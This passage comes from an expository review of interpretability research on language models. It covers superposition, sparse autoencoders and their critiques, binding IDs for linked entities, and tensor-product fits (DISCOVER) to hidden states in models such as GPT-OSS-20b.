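When only feature 1 is active, the ReLU removes the negative readings, and a bias of −0.31 removes the false readings for its two neighbours. The bias also reduces the reading for feature 1 to 0.69. If features are either fully on or fully off, the network can correct this by using vectors 1.2 units long and a bias of −0.45, which gives 1 for feature 1 and 0 for the others.

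When features 1 and 3 are both active, the highest reading is for feature 2, which is absent. With unit vectors and a bias of −0.31, feature 2 is the only one left. If features can take any value between 0 and 1, even a more sophisticated readout could not fix this, because

$$w_1+w_3=0.62\,w_2.$$

The hidden state is exactly the one that feature 2 would produce alone at a strength of 0.62.

Neighbouring features, such as 1 and 2, can be active together without this problem, but five of the ten pairs are not neighbours. The pentagon is a good arrangement only because two features are rarely active together. If each feature is active on 5 percent of inputs, independently of the others, exactly one is active on about 20 percent of inputs, and a pair of non-neighbours is active on about 1 percent. If each feature is active on half of inputs, more than one is active on 81 percent.

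### Composition and superposition as competing strategies

Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, argues that this conflict is general. Chris Olah, who worked on the toy models, wrote the note to clear up a confusion about "distributed" representations, which spread information over several neurons. He takes his examples from the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe, who described several ways for neurons to represent coloured shapes. With four colours and four shapes, there are 16 objects to represent:

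| Code | Neurons | A green square |
|---|---|---|
| Local | 16 | One neuron that stands for green squares |
| Compositional | 8 | The "green" neuron and the "square" neuron |
| Dense | 4 | An arbitrary pattern over all four neurons |

Thorpe treated such codes as points on a scale from local to distributed. Olah sees two separate ways to change a local code. The compositional code changes the features, representing colours and shapes instead of coloured shapes. If the next layer learns how to respond to green from green circles and triangles, it can respond in the same way to a green square. The dense code keeps one feature for each coloured shape but makes these features share neurons. Its pattern for a green square may have nothing in common with its pattern for a green circle, so what the next layer learns about one may not necessarily carry over to the other.

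Although the local code looks wasteful, it can distinguish a red circle and a blue square from a blue circle and a red square. The compositional code runs into the binding problem again, because it activates "red", "blue", "circle" and "square" for both pairs. The local code also shows another weakness of probes. A linear probe for "red" would work perfectly on it by adding up the neurons for the four red objects, even though the code has no feature for red.

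Olah's main argument is about the number of available patterns, which he calls volume. If each of $m$ neurons is either on or off, there are $2^m$ patterns. If $n$ features can occur in any combination, they need $2^n$ patterns, so $n$ cannot be greater than $m$. If only one item occurs at a time, each pattern can stand for a different item, so the neurons can represent $2^m$ items. Ten neurons have 1,024 patterns, and either 10 features that combine freely or 1,024 items that never combine would use all of them.

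A mixture is possible when features combine, but only a few at a time. Suppose that at most two of $n$ features are ever active together. The number of patterns needed is then

$$1+n+\frac{n(n-1)}{2},$$

which counts the cases with no active feature, one and two. For $n=44$ this is 991, so by this count ten neurons have enough patterns for 44 features instead of 10. A network would also need a practical way to read the features, so it might manage fewer. In another of Thorpe's codes, neurons A and B together mean "green", while D and E together mean "square". The colours share one set of neurons and the shapes share another, but any colour can still go with any shape.

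Language seems well suited to such a mixture because most specific topics are absent from most tokens. For example, most tokens don't refer to Martin Luther King, as Elhage and colleagues point out. Results from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse data from a few measurements, support this. If at most $k$ of $d$ features are active, a width proportional to $k\log(d/k)$ can be enough to recover them, according to Shi and colleagues, given suitable feature directions and a readout that searches for a sparse solution. A single linear readout that has to work for every combination of active features needs a width that grows almost as fast as $k^2$. With either method, the required width grows much more slowly with the total number of features than with the number active together.

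### Why storage is not enough

Olah's "composition" means that features can be active together in many combinations. Compositionality in Montague's sense also requires an operation for combining meanings. For "green square", adding two feature vectors may be enough, because the object has both properties. But "small elephant" needs more, since what counts as small depends on the noun. A plain sum of word vectors is also the same for "dog chases cat" and "cat chases dog", whether or not the vectors are orthogonal.

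A network could avoid the problem by having a feature for "cats as subject" and storing it in superposition with thousands of others. Superposition would let the network store the feature, but some other mechanism would have to determine from the sentence that cats are the subject. Superposition is therefore compatible with both a compositional process and a table of memorised phrases.

Some of the confusion comes from the word "superposition". Connectionists had long used it for adding vectors, as when a tensor product code sums its bound pairs of fillers and roles. Adding vectors and storing more features than there are dimensions can each occur without the other. The code for "cats chase dogs" adds two bound pairs, but they don't interfere if the role vectors are at right angles. The pentagon stores five features in two dimensions, but no vectors are added when only one feature is active.

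### Sparse autoencoders

The researchers who built the toy models chose the features, but nobody has a list of the features in a language model, so direct evidence of superposition is hard to get. Shi and colleagues describe a 2023 study in which Wes Gurnee and others found neurons that responded both to a particular compound word and to unrelated phrases. Adding the activations of three such neurons separated one compound almost perfectly from the other word combinations they observed. This is what superposition would look like, but the researchers did not try to show that the model had more features than neurons.

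Sparse autoencoders are the main tool for finding features without choosing them in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that turns a hidden state $h$ into a much longer list $z$, and then tries to rebuild the hidden state from it:

$$z=\sigma(Uh+b),\qquad \hat h=Dz+c.$$

The function $\sigma$ sets many of the numbers to zero. Training rewards an accurate copy of $h$ and also favours, or requires, a list $z$ with few non-zero entries. Researchers call the entries of $z$ latents. Each latent has its own direction, a column of $D$, which is a candidate for a feature direction in the model.

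In the pentagon, an autoencoder with the right five directions could rebuild the state $w_2$ either from latent 2 at a strength of 1 or from latents 1 and 3 at a strength of 1.62 each. The preference for sparsity makes it use latent 2 alone. This is usually right, because features are active alone more often than in pairs, but it is wrong whenever features 1 and 3 were active together.

The method works on large models: researchers have trained autoencoders with 16 million latents on GPT-4 and 34 million on Claude 3 Sonnet, though only about 12 million of the latter ever became active. Many latents respond to things people can recognise, and editing them can change a model's behaviour. The "Texas" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku came from a related method, which imitates part of a layer instead of copying a hidden state. But researchers choose the number of latents before training, so we can't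 use it to count a model's features. Google's team made this point when it released more than 400 autoencoders for its Gemma 2 models, adding that many of the latents probably overlapped.

The criticisms of 2025 and 2026, as Shi and colleagues summarise them, are quite serious:

- Anton Korznikov and colleagues kept an autoencoder's directions at or near their random starting values. When a language model had to predict from a written description when a latent would be active, these autoencoders scored 0.87, and fully trained ones scored 0.90.
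- Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues trained probes on latents instead of hidden states. On average these did worse than ordinary linear probes, even with scarce or mislabelled data, where the latents might have been expected to help.
- Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues found that autoencoders could not compete with simpler methods, such as prompting, at steering a model or detecting concepts.

The first result is the most damaging to claims about features, because it shows that latents can look meaningful even if training has barely moved their directions. Some results do depend on training, though. In one test, researchers edited two latents to reproduce the effect of a different input, and an autoencoder with frozen directions did much worse than a trained one. The other two results are about usefulness. An autoencoder could find a model's real features and still detect a concept less well than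 a probe trained on labelled examples of it.

Another weakness is that the preference for sparsity pushes the autoencoder towards Thorpe's local code, even if the model itself uses the compositional one. A green square activates two latents if "green" and "square" are separate, but only one if the autoencoder has a latent for green squares. Shi and colleagues describe a related effect called absorption, in which a specific latent takes over some of the cases that a general one should cover. One design also requires the first part of the list of latents to rebuild the hidden state by itself. In Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters, this reduced a measure of absorption from 0.49 to 0.05. That test used latents for the first letters of words, so the result may not hold for phrases.

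### Features that are not single directions

Sparse autoencoders also rely on the assumption that each feature is one direction. Joshua Engels and colleagues found representations of days, months and years that lie on circles, each in a two-dimensional part of the hidden state. When they replaced that part with the same part from another prompt, the model's answers changed on two simple tasks, so the model used that part to answer.

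A week fits a circle better than a line because Sunday is next to Monday. In an ideal arrangement, each day would be about 51 degrees from the next, and "three days later" would be a turn of about 154 degrees from any starting day. The pentagon's features also lie on a circle, but neighbouring features need not be related, and a turn of 72 degrees has no meaning. A circle of days could support a rule for combining a day with a number, though its shape alone does not show that a model applies such a rule.

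Researchers disagree about how to interpret the circles. Shi and colleagues note that the circles could also arise when a network compresses several correlated features, each with a single direction, into too few dimensions. In that case, the toy models would need data with more realistic correlations, but the linear representation hypothesis could still hold.

### Superposition and model size

Superposition may help explain why larger language models make better predictions. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, trained toy models in which some features were much more common than others. When a model stored nearly all of the features, its loss (the error that training minimises) was inversely proportional to its width over a wide range of feature frequencies. This is because the squared dot product of two random unit vectors in $m$ dimensions averages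 $1/m$, so doubling the width halves the interference between features.

Liu and colleagues then examined four families of language models with up to about 70 billion parameters. These models must score more than 50,000 tokens from a hidden state with at most a few thousand numbers, so the tokens' vectors have to overlap. After subtracting the loss that does not depend on size, they found that the rest fell in proportion to $1/m^{0.91}$, close to the predicted $1/m$. The result is suggestive, but they treated tokens as the features and measured overlaps only in the final matrix. Wider models also tend to have more layers, which could account for some of the drop in loss.

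*Emergent phases of superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026) shows when the $1/m$ rule should apply. The experiments used 10,000 equally common features, of which 50 were active on average. Narrow models stored more features than they had dimensions, but not all 10,000, and their loss fell only slowly as width increased. Above a critical width, the models stored every feature and the loss fell roughly as $1/m$. The critical width is approximately proportional to $E\log(n/E)$, where $E$ is the average number of active features and $n$ is the total number of features.

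Doubling $E$ roughly quadruples the loss in models well above the critical width, but only doubles it in models well below that width, where most of the loss comes from features the model has dropped. Having more features active together therefore increases the loss by a larger factor in models that use superposition to store every feature. Liu and colleagues found that the loss was roughly proportional to $E$, but their inputs had only a few active features.

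*Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (2026) extends this line of work from a model's size to how its loss falls during training.

### Computing with superposed features

A network that combines features has to compute new ones. For two features that are either 0 or 1, a single neuron can compute whether both are present:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(\text{green}+\text{square}-1).$$

A neuron could detect a green square by outputting 1 when "green" and "square" are both present and 0 otherwise. But a separate neuron for every pair of features would mean 499,500 neurons for 1,000 features. Elhage and colleagues had already trained a small network in which the same neurons helped compute several absolute values. According to Shi and colleagues, Kaarel Hänni and others proved in 2024 that the same neurons can also help detect many pairs. Hänni and colleagues connect each neuron to a random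 selection of features, so that it becomes active when at least two of them are present. Averaging the neurons connected to both "green" and "square" then shows whether both are present. Other features sometimes activate these neurons, but the resulting error stays small if few features are active. The proof applies to very large networks. For a million features, one factor alone in its estimate of the number of neurons is about 25 billion.

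Computing new features takes more dimensions than storing them. Micah Adler and Nir Shavit showed in 2024 that storing $d$ on-or-off features, few of them active at once, takes a number of dimensions proportional to $\log d$. A network of fixed depth and precision that can be set to compute the AND of each pair in any chosen list of $d$ pairs of features needs a width of at least about $\sqrt{d\log d}$. If $d$ is a million, storage takes about 20 dimensions and computation about 4,500, ignoring constant factors. A network built for one particular list can be smaller.

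It is less clear that training produces such computation. In 2025 Dan Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 neurons to apply a ReLU to each of 100 features. It did better than a network that handled 50 features perfectly and ignored the rest, so it seemed to compute more functions than it had neurons. A 2026 study by Bhagat and colleagues found that the set-up had accidentally mixed the features together in the target outputs, and that the advantage disappeared without the mixing. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim then trained a network on the task without the mixing, but with a different loss that penalised large errors more heavily. This network did share its neurons, with each feature using five to seven of them and each neuron serving ten to twelve features. Whether a small network learns to compute in superposition depends on details of its training, and we can't tell from these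 experiments which case is closer to a language model.

Hänni and colleagues also found that suitable *random* one-layer networks contain every pairwise combination in a form that a linear readout can recover. So even if a probe can read "green and square" from a model's hidden state, the model may never have learned to combine the two features.

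## How do language models record which word plays which role?

A hidden state can contain the features "green", "square", "blue" and "circle" without recording which shape is green. Researchers have found signs of two solutions in language models. If the linked words have separate hidden states, the model can mark those states with matching labels. If a single hidden state has to summarise a whole sentence, the model appears to use something close to a tensor product representation, in which a network multiplies each word's vector by a vector for its role. In both cases, researchers have edited the links and changed the model's answers as predicted, but most of the evidence comes from short, artificial texts.

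### Ways to combine two vectors

Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, sort most of the proposed mechanisms into three classes, which use matrices, tensor products or relations between tokens. In the simplest matrix method, a network represents the ordered pair $(x,y)$ as

$$r=Ax+By,$$

where $A$ and $B$ are fixed matrices. Suppose $A$ leaves a vector unchanged and $B$ swaps its two numbers. With "cats" as (2, 1) and "dogs" as (0, 3), "cats chase dogs" becomes (2, 1) + (3, 0) = (5, 1), while "dogs chase cats" becomes (0, 3) + (1, 2) = (1, 5). Two numbers are too few to recover both words, but long vectors and random matrices usually allow it, with some interference.

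Attention does something similar, because each head multiplies the information it moves by its own matrix. Each head could therefore write to its own "slot", although nothing guarantees that the slots stay well separated.

Matrix binding would complicate the search for features. Suppose one layer copies information from each token to the next. "This word is toxic" might then have the direction $v$, and "the previous word was toxic" the direction $Av$. A sparse autoencoder would list these as two unrelated features, which Wattenberg and Viégas call echo features. A probe might detect toxic text well using $Av$ alone, but making the model write less toxic text might require editing both directions by different amounts. Wattenberg and Viégas suggest this could explain why the best directions for predicting behaviour often differ from the best directions for changing it, but they did not observe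 this effect.

In the third class, the model stores a relation across two or more hidden states. Examples include a system of labels and the parse tree that Hewitt and Manning recovered from the distances between BERT's word vectors.

### Matching labels

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, gave models texts that placed Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, then asked where one of them lived. They proposed that the model adds a label, which they call a binding ID, to both members of a pair:

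$$\begin{aligned}h_{\text{Alice}}&=\text{Alice}+p_1, & h_{\text{France}}&=\text{France}+c_1,\\ h_{\text{Bob}}&=\text{Bob}+p_2, & h_{\text{Thailand}}&=\text{Thailand}+c_2.\end{aligned}$$

To answer a question about Bob, the model retrieves the country whose label matches his. Bob's label $p_2$ and the country's label $c_2$ can be different vectors, as long as later layers treat them as a match. These labels record which words belong together, whereas a role such as "subject" records what part a word plays.

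We can't observe $c_1$ or $c_2$ directly, but we can estimate the difference between them. Feng and Steinhardt averaged the hidden states of the second country over 500 texts and subtracted the average for the first country. The countries themselves vary from text to text, so they roughly cancel out and leave $c_2-c_1$. Adding this difference to the state for "France" and subtracting it from the state for "Thailand" swaps the labels without changing the countries. Feng and Steinhardt tried this on a LLaMA model with 30 billion parameters:

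| Edit | Alice: original answer | Bob: original answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Swap the countries' labels | 0% | 3% |
| Swap the people's labels | 0% | 1% |
| Swap both | 97% | 99% |

The scores compare only the answers that fit the countries in the text. If the edits had merely confused the model, it would have scored about 50 percent, so a score near zero means that it answered as if Alice were in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. The last row is even better evidence, because two edits that each reverse the answers cancel out when combined. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

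The labels also work across tasks. With three people and three countries, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the labels with ones estimated from other kinds of text. Labels from the same task gave 88 percent accuracy, those from a task about coloured shapes gave 71 percent, and random vectors gave 31 percent, about chance. Labels from a task with answers several tokens long gave only 47 percent.

Every sufficiently large LLaMA and Pythia model tested used such labels, but not for every task. In one question-answering task, the model used a different mechanism, called direct binding.

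### Longer lists

Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, found that hidden states also record the order in which items appeared, and that editing this information changes how the model pairs them. In another experiment, Feng and Steinhardt altered the position information that the model uses in attention, as if the two people had changed places, and the answers stayed almost the same. These results are compatible if the model stores something like "first pair" in a hidden state while reading and uses that stored information afterwards.

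Feng and Steinhardt used texts with only two or three pairs. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, used up to 20 groups of items and tested nine models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They designed pairs of texts to separate three ways of finding an answer. In simplified form:

```
Text 1:  Ann–ale   Joe–jam   Pete–pie   Tim–tea    What does Tim love?
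Text 2:  Joe–ale   Ann–pie   Pete–jam   Tim–tea    What does Ann love?
```

They took the hidden state at the end of text 2, just before the model retrieves its answer, and inserted it at the same place in text 1. The new answer depends on what that state contains:

- "Jam" if it contains the position of the pair, since Ann was in the second pair of text 2.
- "Ale" if it contains the name "Ann", because that is what Ann loves in text 1.
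- "Pie" if it contains a pointer to the word "pie".

The models used all three mechanisms. With 20 groups, position accounted for nearly all answers about the first and last groups, but for only about 20 percent of answers about the middle groups in a small Gemma model. For the middle groups, the position signal was imprecise and often led to a neighbouring group, and the model relied more on names and pointers. An equation that combined all three mechanisms closely matched the model's probabilities, with a similarity of 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1. An equation that used only position scored 0.44, which was worse than giving every item the same probability.

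The model uses the pointer because a position can draw only on earlier text. If the text says "Tim loves tea" and the question is "Who loves tea?", the hidden state at "Tim" cannot contain "tea", which comes later, so the model needs another way to get from "tea" back to "Tim".

Gur-Arieh and colleagues checked that the state held a pointer and not the answer itself by using a second text whose answer, "cod", did not appear in the first. Inserting the state from the second text into the model's run on the first did not make the model output "cod", but inserting the state from one layer later did. So at the earlier layer, the model had located the answer but not yet retrieved it.

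These experiments suggest that models mark linked words, but show that no single set of labels explains how models retrieve those words. The models tested date from 2024, and newer ones may rely on a different mixture of methods.

### Fitting an equation to a network

A model can simply add labels to words when each word has its own hidden state. If one vector has to hold the whole sentence, addition fails, because

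$$(\text{cats}+r_1)+(\text{dogs}+r_2)=(\text{dogs}+r_1)+(\text{cats}+r_2).$$

A tensor product representation avoids this by multiplying each filler by its role before adding. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested whether ordinary networks learn such a code. One of the researchers is Smolensky, who introduced these representations in 1987 as a way to design networks. Their method, DISCOVER, tries to reproduce a network's vectors with the equation

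$$E=W\Big(\sum_i f_i\otimes r_i\Big)+b,$$

where $f_i$ is a filler vector, $r_i$ is the vector for its role, and $W$ and $b$ convert the sum into a vector of the network's own size. The conversion allows the network's code to be a stretched, rotated or shifted version of the original, which would look like a meaningless list of numbers to a person.

Their simplest example is a recurrent network that reverses lists of letters. An encoder turns "Q M Z" into a vector of 64 numbers, from which a decoder produces "Z M Q". DISCOVER works as follows:

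1. The researchers choose a role scheme, which is a rule that assigns a role to each letter.
2. They adjust the filler vectors, the role vectors, $W$ and $b$ until the equation's results are as close as possible to the encoder's vectors.
3. They use the equation to compute vectors for new lists and give these to the decoder.
4. They count how often the decoder produces the whole reversed list correctly.

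The encoder has no part in steps 3 and 4, so the equation has to supply everything the decoder needs. The researchers tried five role schemes. For the list "Q M Z C", these assign the following roles:

| Scheme | Q | M | Z | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the left | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
| From the right | 4th | 3rd | 2nd | 1st |
| Both directions | 1st and 4th | 2nd and 3rd | 3rd and 2nd | 4th and 1st |
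| Neighbours | start, M | Q, Z | M, C | Z, end |
| No order | same | same | same | same |

They trained ten copies of the network. Counting from both directions gave at least 99.98 percent accuracy for every copy. Counting from the right did almost as well and counting from the left did poorly, which makes sense because a reversed list begins with the last letter. Giving every letter the same role also failed, since the vector then does not record the order.

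A good fit is informative because the equation allows only a narrow range of codes. For example, if roles count from the left, the vectors must satisfy

$$E(\text{QMZ})-E(\text{QS})+E(\text{VS})=E(\text{VMZ}).$$

Subtracting "QS" and adding "VS" replaces Q with V in the first position, and the two S's cancel. A network does not have to follow this rule. The number of adjustable values does not explain the fit, because the scheme based on neighbours has 729 possible roles and did worse than counting from both directions, which has only 21.

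McCoy and colleagues repeated this with four types of network and three tasks. Counting from both directions gave an average accuracy of at least 97 percent in each of the 12 combinations. They also trained networks to put letters in alphabetical order, a task where the original order is irrelevant. Giving every letter the same role fitted these networks reasonably well, so networks seem to encode order mainly when the task requires it.

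### Full stops in seven language models

A language model has a hidden state for every token at every layer, so it is less obvious which vector to approximate. McCoy and colleagues chose the hidden states at the full stop ending a sentence or list, because earlier studies had found that models collect information about the preceding text there. They examined five layers in each of seven models, including GPT-2-XL, Gemma-3-27b and GPT-OSS-20b.

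They first trained a separate decoder to reconstruct the preceding text, word for word, from the hidden state at the full stop. They then gave this decoder vectors from the equation instead. For sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", the decoder was always right with either kind of vector. For lists of three to five nouns, it was typically right more than 85 percent of the time with the real hidden states, and about as often with the equation's vectors.

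For more complex sentences, the decoder was more accurate on the equation's vectors than on the real hidden states, even though it had not been trained on the equation's vectors. For the middle layer of GPT-OSS-20b, accuracy was 96 percent with the equation's vectors and 71 percent with the real hidden states. The researchers' explanation is that the model's code is a noisy version of a tensor product code, and that the decoder learns to rely on the regular part, which the equation reproduces without the noise.

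A simplified example shows how this could happen. Suppose a measurement of the hidden state averages 1 when "spy" is the subject and 0 otherwise. If the measurement varies between 0.4 and 1.6 across sentences with "spy" as the subject, a decoder that requires at least 0.5 will sometimes make mistakes. It would not make these mistakes if an equation supplied the average, 1, for every such sentence.

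This explanation is reasonable, but the equation also has an unfair advantage because it works from the original sentence. If the language model no longer represents an adjective by the full stop, the equation restores it. Noise for this decoder may also be information about something else that the language model needs. The result shows that the decoder relies on a regular code, but it doesn't show that the language model would do better with a cleaner one.

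The researchers were also surprised that counting positions from both ends fitted complex sentences much better than using each word's place in a syntax tree. To check whether this was because the decoder only had to repeat the words in order, they trained new decoders to write out parse trees, but counting positions still fitted better. So the hidden state at a full stop seems closer to a numbered list of words than to a parse tree.

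### Replacing the input of GPT-OSS-20b

A separate decoder can use information that the language model itself does not use. McCoy and colleagues therefore tested the equation's vectors in GPT-OSS-20b itself. At every layer, they replaced the hidden states of the input with these vectors, leaving only those of fixed text, such as the instructions, unchanged. The model then had to complete six tasks: doing short calculations, solving syllogisms, predicting the output of small Python programs, and turning sentences into the passive, the present tense or a yes/no question.

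In the scheme that worked best, each hidden state contains the current word and all earlier ones. A role combines the position of the word it describes with the position of the word whose hidden state it is in. For "The spy helped the poet", the hidden state at "helped" would contain:

```
The      subject's article, in the verb's hidden state
spy      subject noun, in the verb's hidden state
helped   verb, in the verb's hidden state
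```

With this scheme, the model's accuracy was within 2.36 percentage points of normal on every task, with the largest gap on arithmetic. Its normal accuracy was 76 percent on syllogisms and at least 94 percent on every other task. Schemes that put only one word in each hidden state did worse, which suggests that GPT-OSS-20b combines several words in a single hidden state.

The researchers also edited parts of the real hidden states. Take "The economists stopped the polite tourists". To make the economists polite, we subtract "polite" in its role as the object's adjective and add it in the role of the subject's adjective:

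$$h'=h+W\big(\text{polite}\otimes(r_{\text{subject adj.}}-r_{\text{object adj.}})\big).$$

The word "polite" stays where it was in the prompt, but the model should respond as if it described the economists. Since other hidden states also contain "polite", the researchers had to make a corresponding edit in each of them. They tried 31 kinds of edit, which succeeded 90.3 percent of the time on average. Some examples are:

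| Edit | Success |
|---|---|
| Change 3 to 8 in −2 + 3 × −4, so the answer is −34 instead of −14 | 97.8% |
| Swap two numbers in a calculation | 97.8% |
| Move a letter from one Python list to another | 95.0% |
| Move an adjective from the object to the subject | 98.0% |
| Move a phrase such as "near the runner" from the object to the subject | 89.2% |
| Move a relative clause from the object to the subject | 95.8% |

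Moving a relative clause is a demanding test because its verb may have to change from singular to plural to agree with the new noun. The model made this change too, so it was doing more than reordering the same words.

McCoy and colleagues also tried editing only the word's own hidden state. This worked almost as well when they changed which word it was, but much less well when they changed its role. So a word's identity seems to be stored mostly in its own hidden state, while information about structure is spread over many hidden states.

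For the passive and present-tense tasks, edits that followed the structure of the sentence usually succeeded, but edits that followed only the order of its words did not. A numbered list of words may be enough to describe the full stop, but it does not explain how GPT-OSS-20b performs these tasks.

### Combinations that the equation had not seen

A network could also have a separate, unrelated feature for every combination, such as "cats as subject" and "cats as object", and the equation can sometimes fit such a code too. To rule this out, McCoy and colleagues withheld some combinations when they fitted the equation. For example, the letter C might never be in third place in the fitting data. If the network combines letters and positions systematically, the equation can still predict the vector for C in third place from C in other places and other letters in third place. This prediction fails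 if each combination has an unrelated vector.

Suppose the test list is "A M C D Q W", and the equation has never seen A, C or D in these positions. Even with unrelated vectors, it could place M, Q and W correctly and guess how to put the other three letters in the three remaining gaps. There are $3!=6$ ways to do this, so it would be right one time in six. With $n$ new combinations, the baseline is

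$$\frac{1}{n!}.$$

This is 100 percent for one new combination, 50 percent for two, 17 percent for three and about 4 percent for four. The test is therefore informative only when a list or sentence contains several new combinations.

With several new combinations, the equation did better than this for every letter network except one of the transformers, for the full stops of all seven language models, and for every GPT-OSS-20b task except arithmetic. The results for some letter networks varied a lot between training runs. The researchers also tested the method on networks whose codes they knew, and it generalised when the code was systematic but failed when each combination had an unrelated vector.

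The researchers withheld these combinations only from the equation, so the target networks had still seen them. The test therefore examines how a network represents combinations it knows, not whether it can handle new ones. The distinction matters because networks trained on COGS, another test, often failed when a familiar noun appeared in a new position.

McCoy and colleagues suggest that a network may develop systematic vectors only for combinations that appear in its training data. They compare this to a lookup table of word vectors, in which the vectors for "king" and "queen" may be systematically related, but the vector for "queen" would be arbitrary if the word had never appeared in the training text, however regular the rest of the table was. They have not shown that this explains the failures on COGS, but the possibility is a good reason not to assume that a network with compositional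 representations will generalise compositionally.

### How much does a good fit establish?

The most important limitation is that people supply the roles. In the Python task, for example, the researchers' program labels a certain letter as the second item in the list called x. The researchers reply that they fixed the roles in advance to study how networks represent structure separately from which structures they represent. They also point to a 2020 version of DISCOVER that learned its own roles. The reply is fair, but it leaves open whether a scheme that nobody tried would fit just as well.

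An equation can also fit a network that uses a simpler scheme for roles. For example, if a network only counts positions from the left, an equation that counts from both ends can still fit it by using the same vector for "first of three" and "first of four". So a good fit shows that the equation has all the information the decoder uses, but some of the equation's distinctions may not exist in the network. McCoy and colleagues accept this, and say they aimed to show that *some* tensor product representation fits. The edits are better evidence of which roles a network distinguishes. Moving "polite" from the object to the subject changed the output as predicted, so GPT-OSS-20b must distinguish between those roles.

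Nor does the fit show that a network uses tensor products as opposed to a related method. For any fixed role $r$, the expression $W(f\otimes r)$ is a linear function of $f$, so we can write it as

$$W(f\otimes r)=A_r f,$$

where $A_r$ is a matrix that depends on the role. This is the matrix method that Wattenberg and Viégas describe. McCoy and colleagues note that all the major methods of this kind, including Plate's holographic representations, are special cases of their equation. They say that they are not committed to any one of them, only to what the methods have in common, which is that the role changes the filler's vector before the network adds everything up.

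The tasks are also narrow. Each calculation has three numbers and one of two forms, and the sentences come from a small grammar. As the researchers acknowledge, a simple program could do all of these tasks perfectly, so we would most expect to find symbolic structure here. Only one language model completed the tasks with its hidden states replaced. Applying the method to ordinary text would require a role scheme for such text, which nobody has.

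DISCOVER also does not explain how a network produces its vectors. The researchers compare their work to describing a complete feather without studying how feathers grow. In Nefdt's terms, the results are better evidence of state compositionality than of process compositionality. The edits do show that the parts affect the answer, but not how the model built those parts from the prompt.

McCoy and colleagues conclude that networks approximate symbol systems without exactly implementing them, a position Smolensky called limitivism in 1988. They point out that their approximations and edits usually work, but not always. The failures are weak evidence that networks only approximate symbol systems, because a poor choice of roles or an imperfectly fitted equation could also cause them. McCoy and colleagues themselves say that a poor choice of roles may explain the lower scores on alphabetical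 sorting. The better result from the equation's vectors at full stops is stronger evidence, although the equation had access to the original sentence.

According to McCoy and colleagues, a companion paper, *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026), argues that tensor product structure can explain why several existing interpretability methods work. McCoy co-wrote that paper, so it is not an independent assessment. Viégas, Wattenberg and a colleague provided more independent support in 2026, when they proposed a probe that reads similar information from transformers. When the main study appeared, its researchers had released only part of their code, which makes it harder for others to check the results on GPT-OSS-20b or try different roles.
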